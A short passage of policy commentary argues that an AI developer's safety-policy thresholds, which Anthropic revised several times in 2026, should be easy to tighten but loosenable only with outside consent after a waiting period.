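Thresholds sometimes need to change, because people will set some of them badly. Anthropic issued four more versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and published marked-up copies showing the changes. That is good practice, but the company still decides on the changes. A stronger arrangement would let it tighten a threshold immediately, but loosen one only with the consent of an outside body and after a waiting period. The waiting period should be at least as long as the response time, so that a government that objected would have time to put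 its own rule in place.
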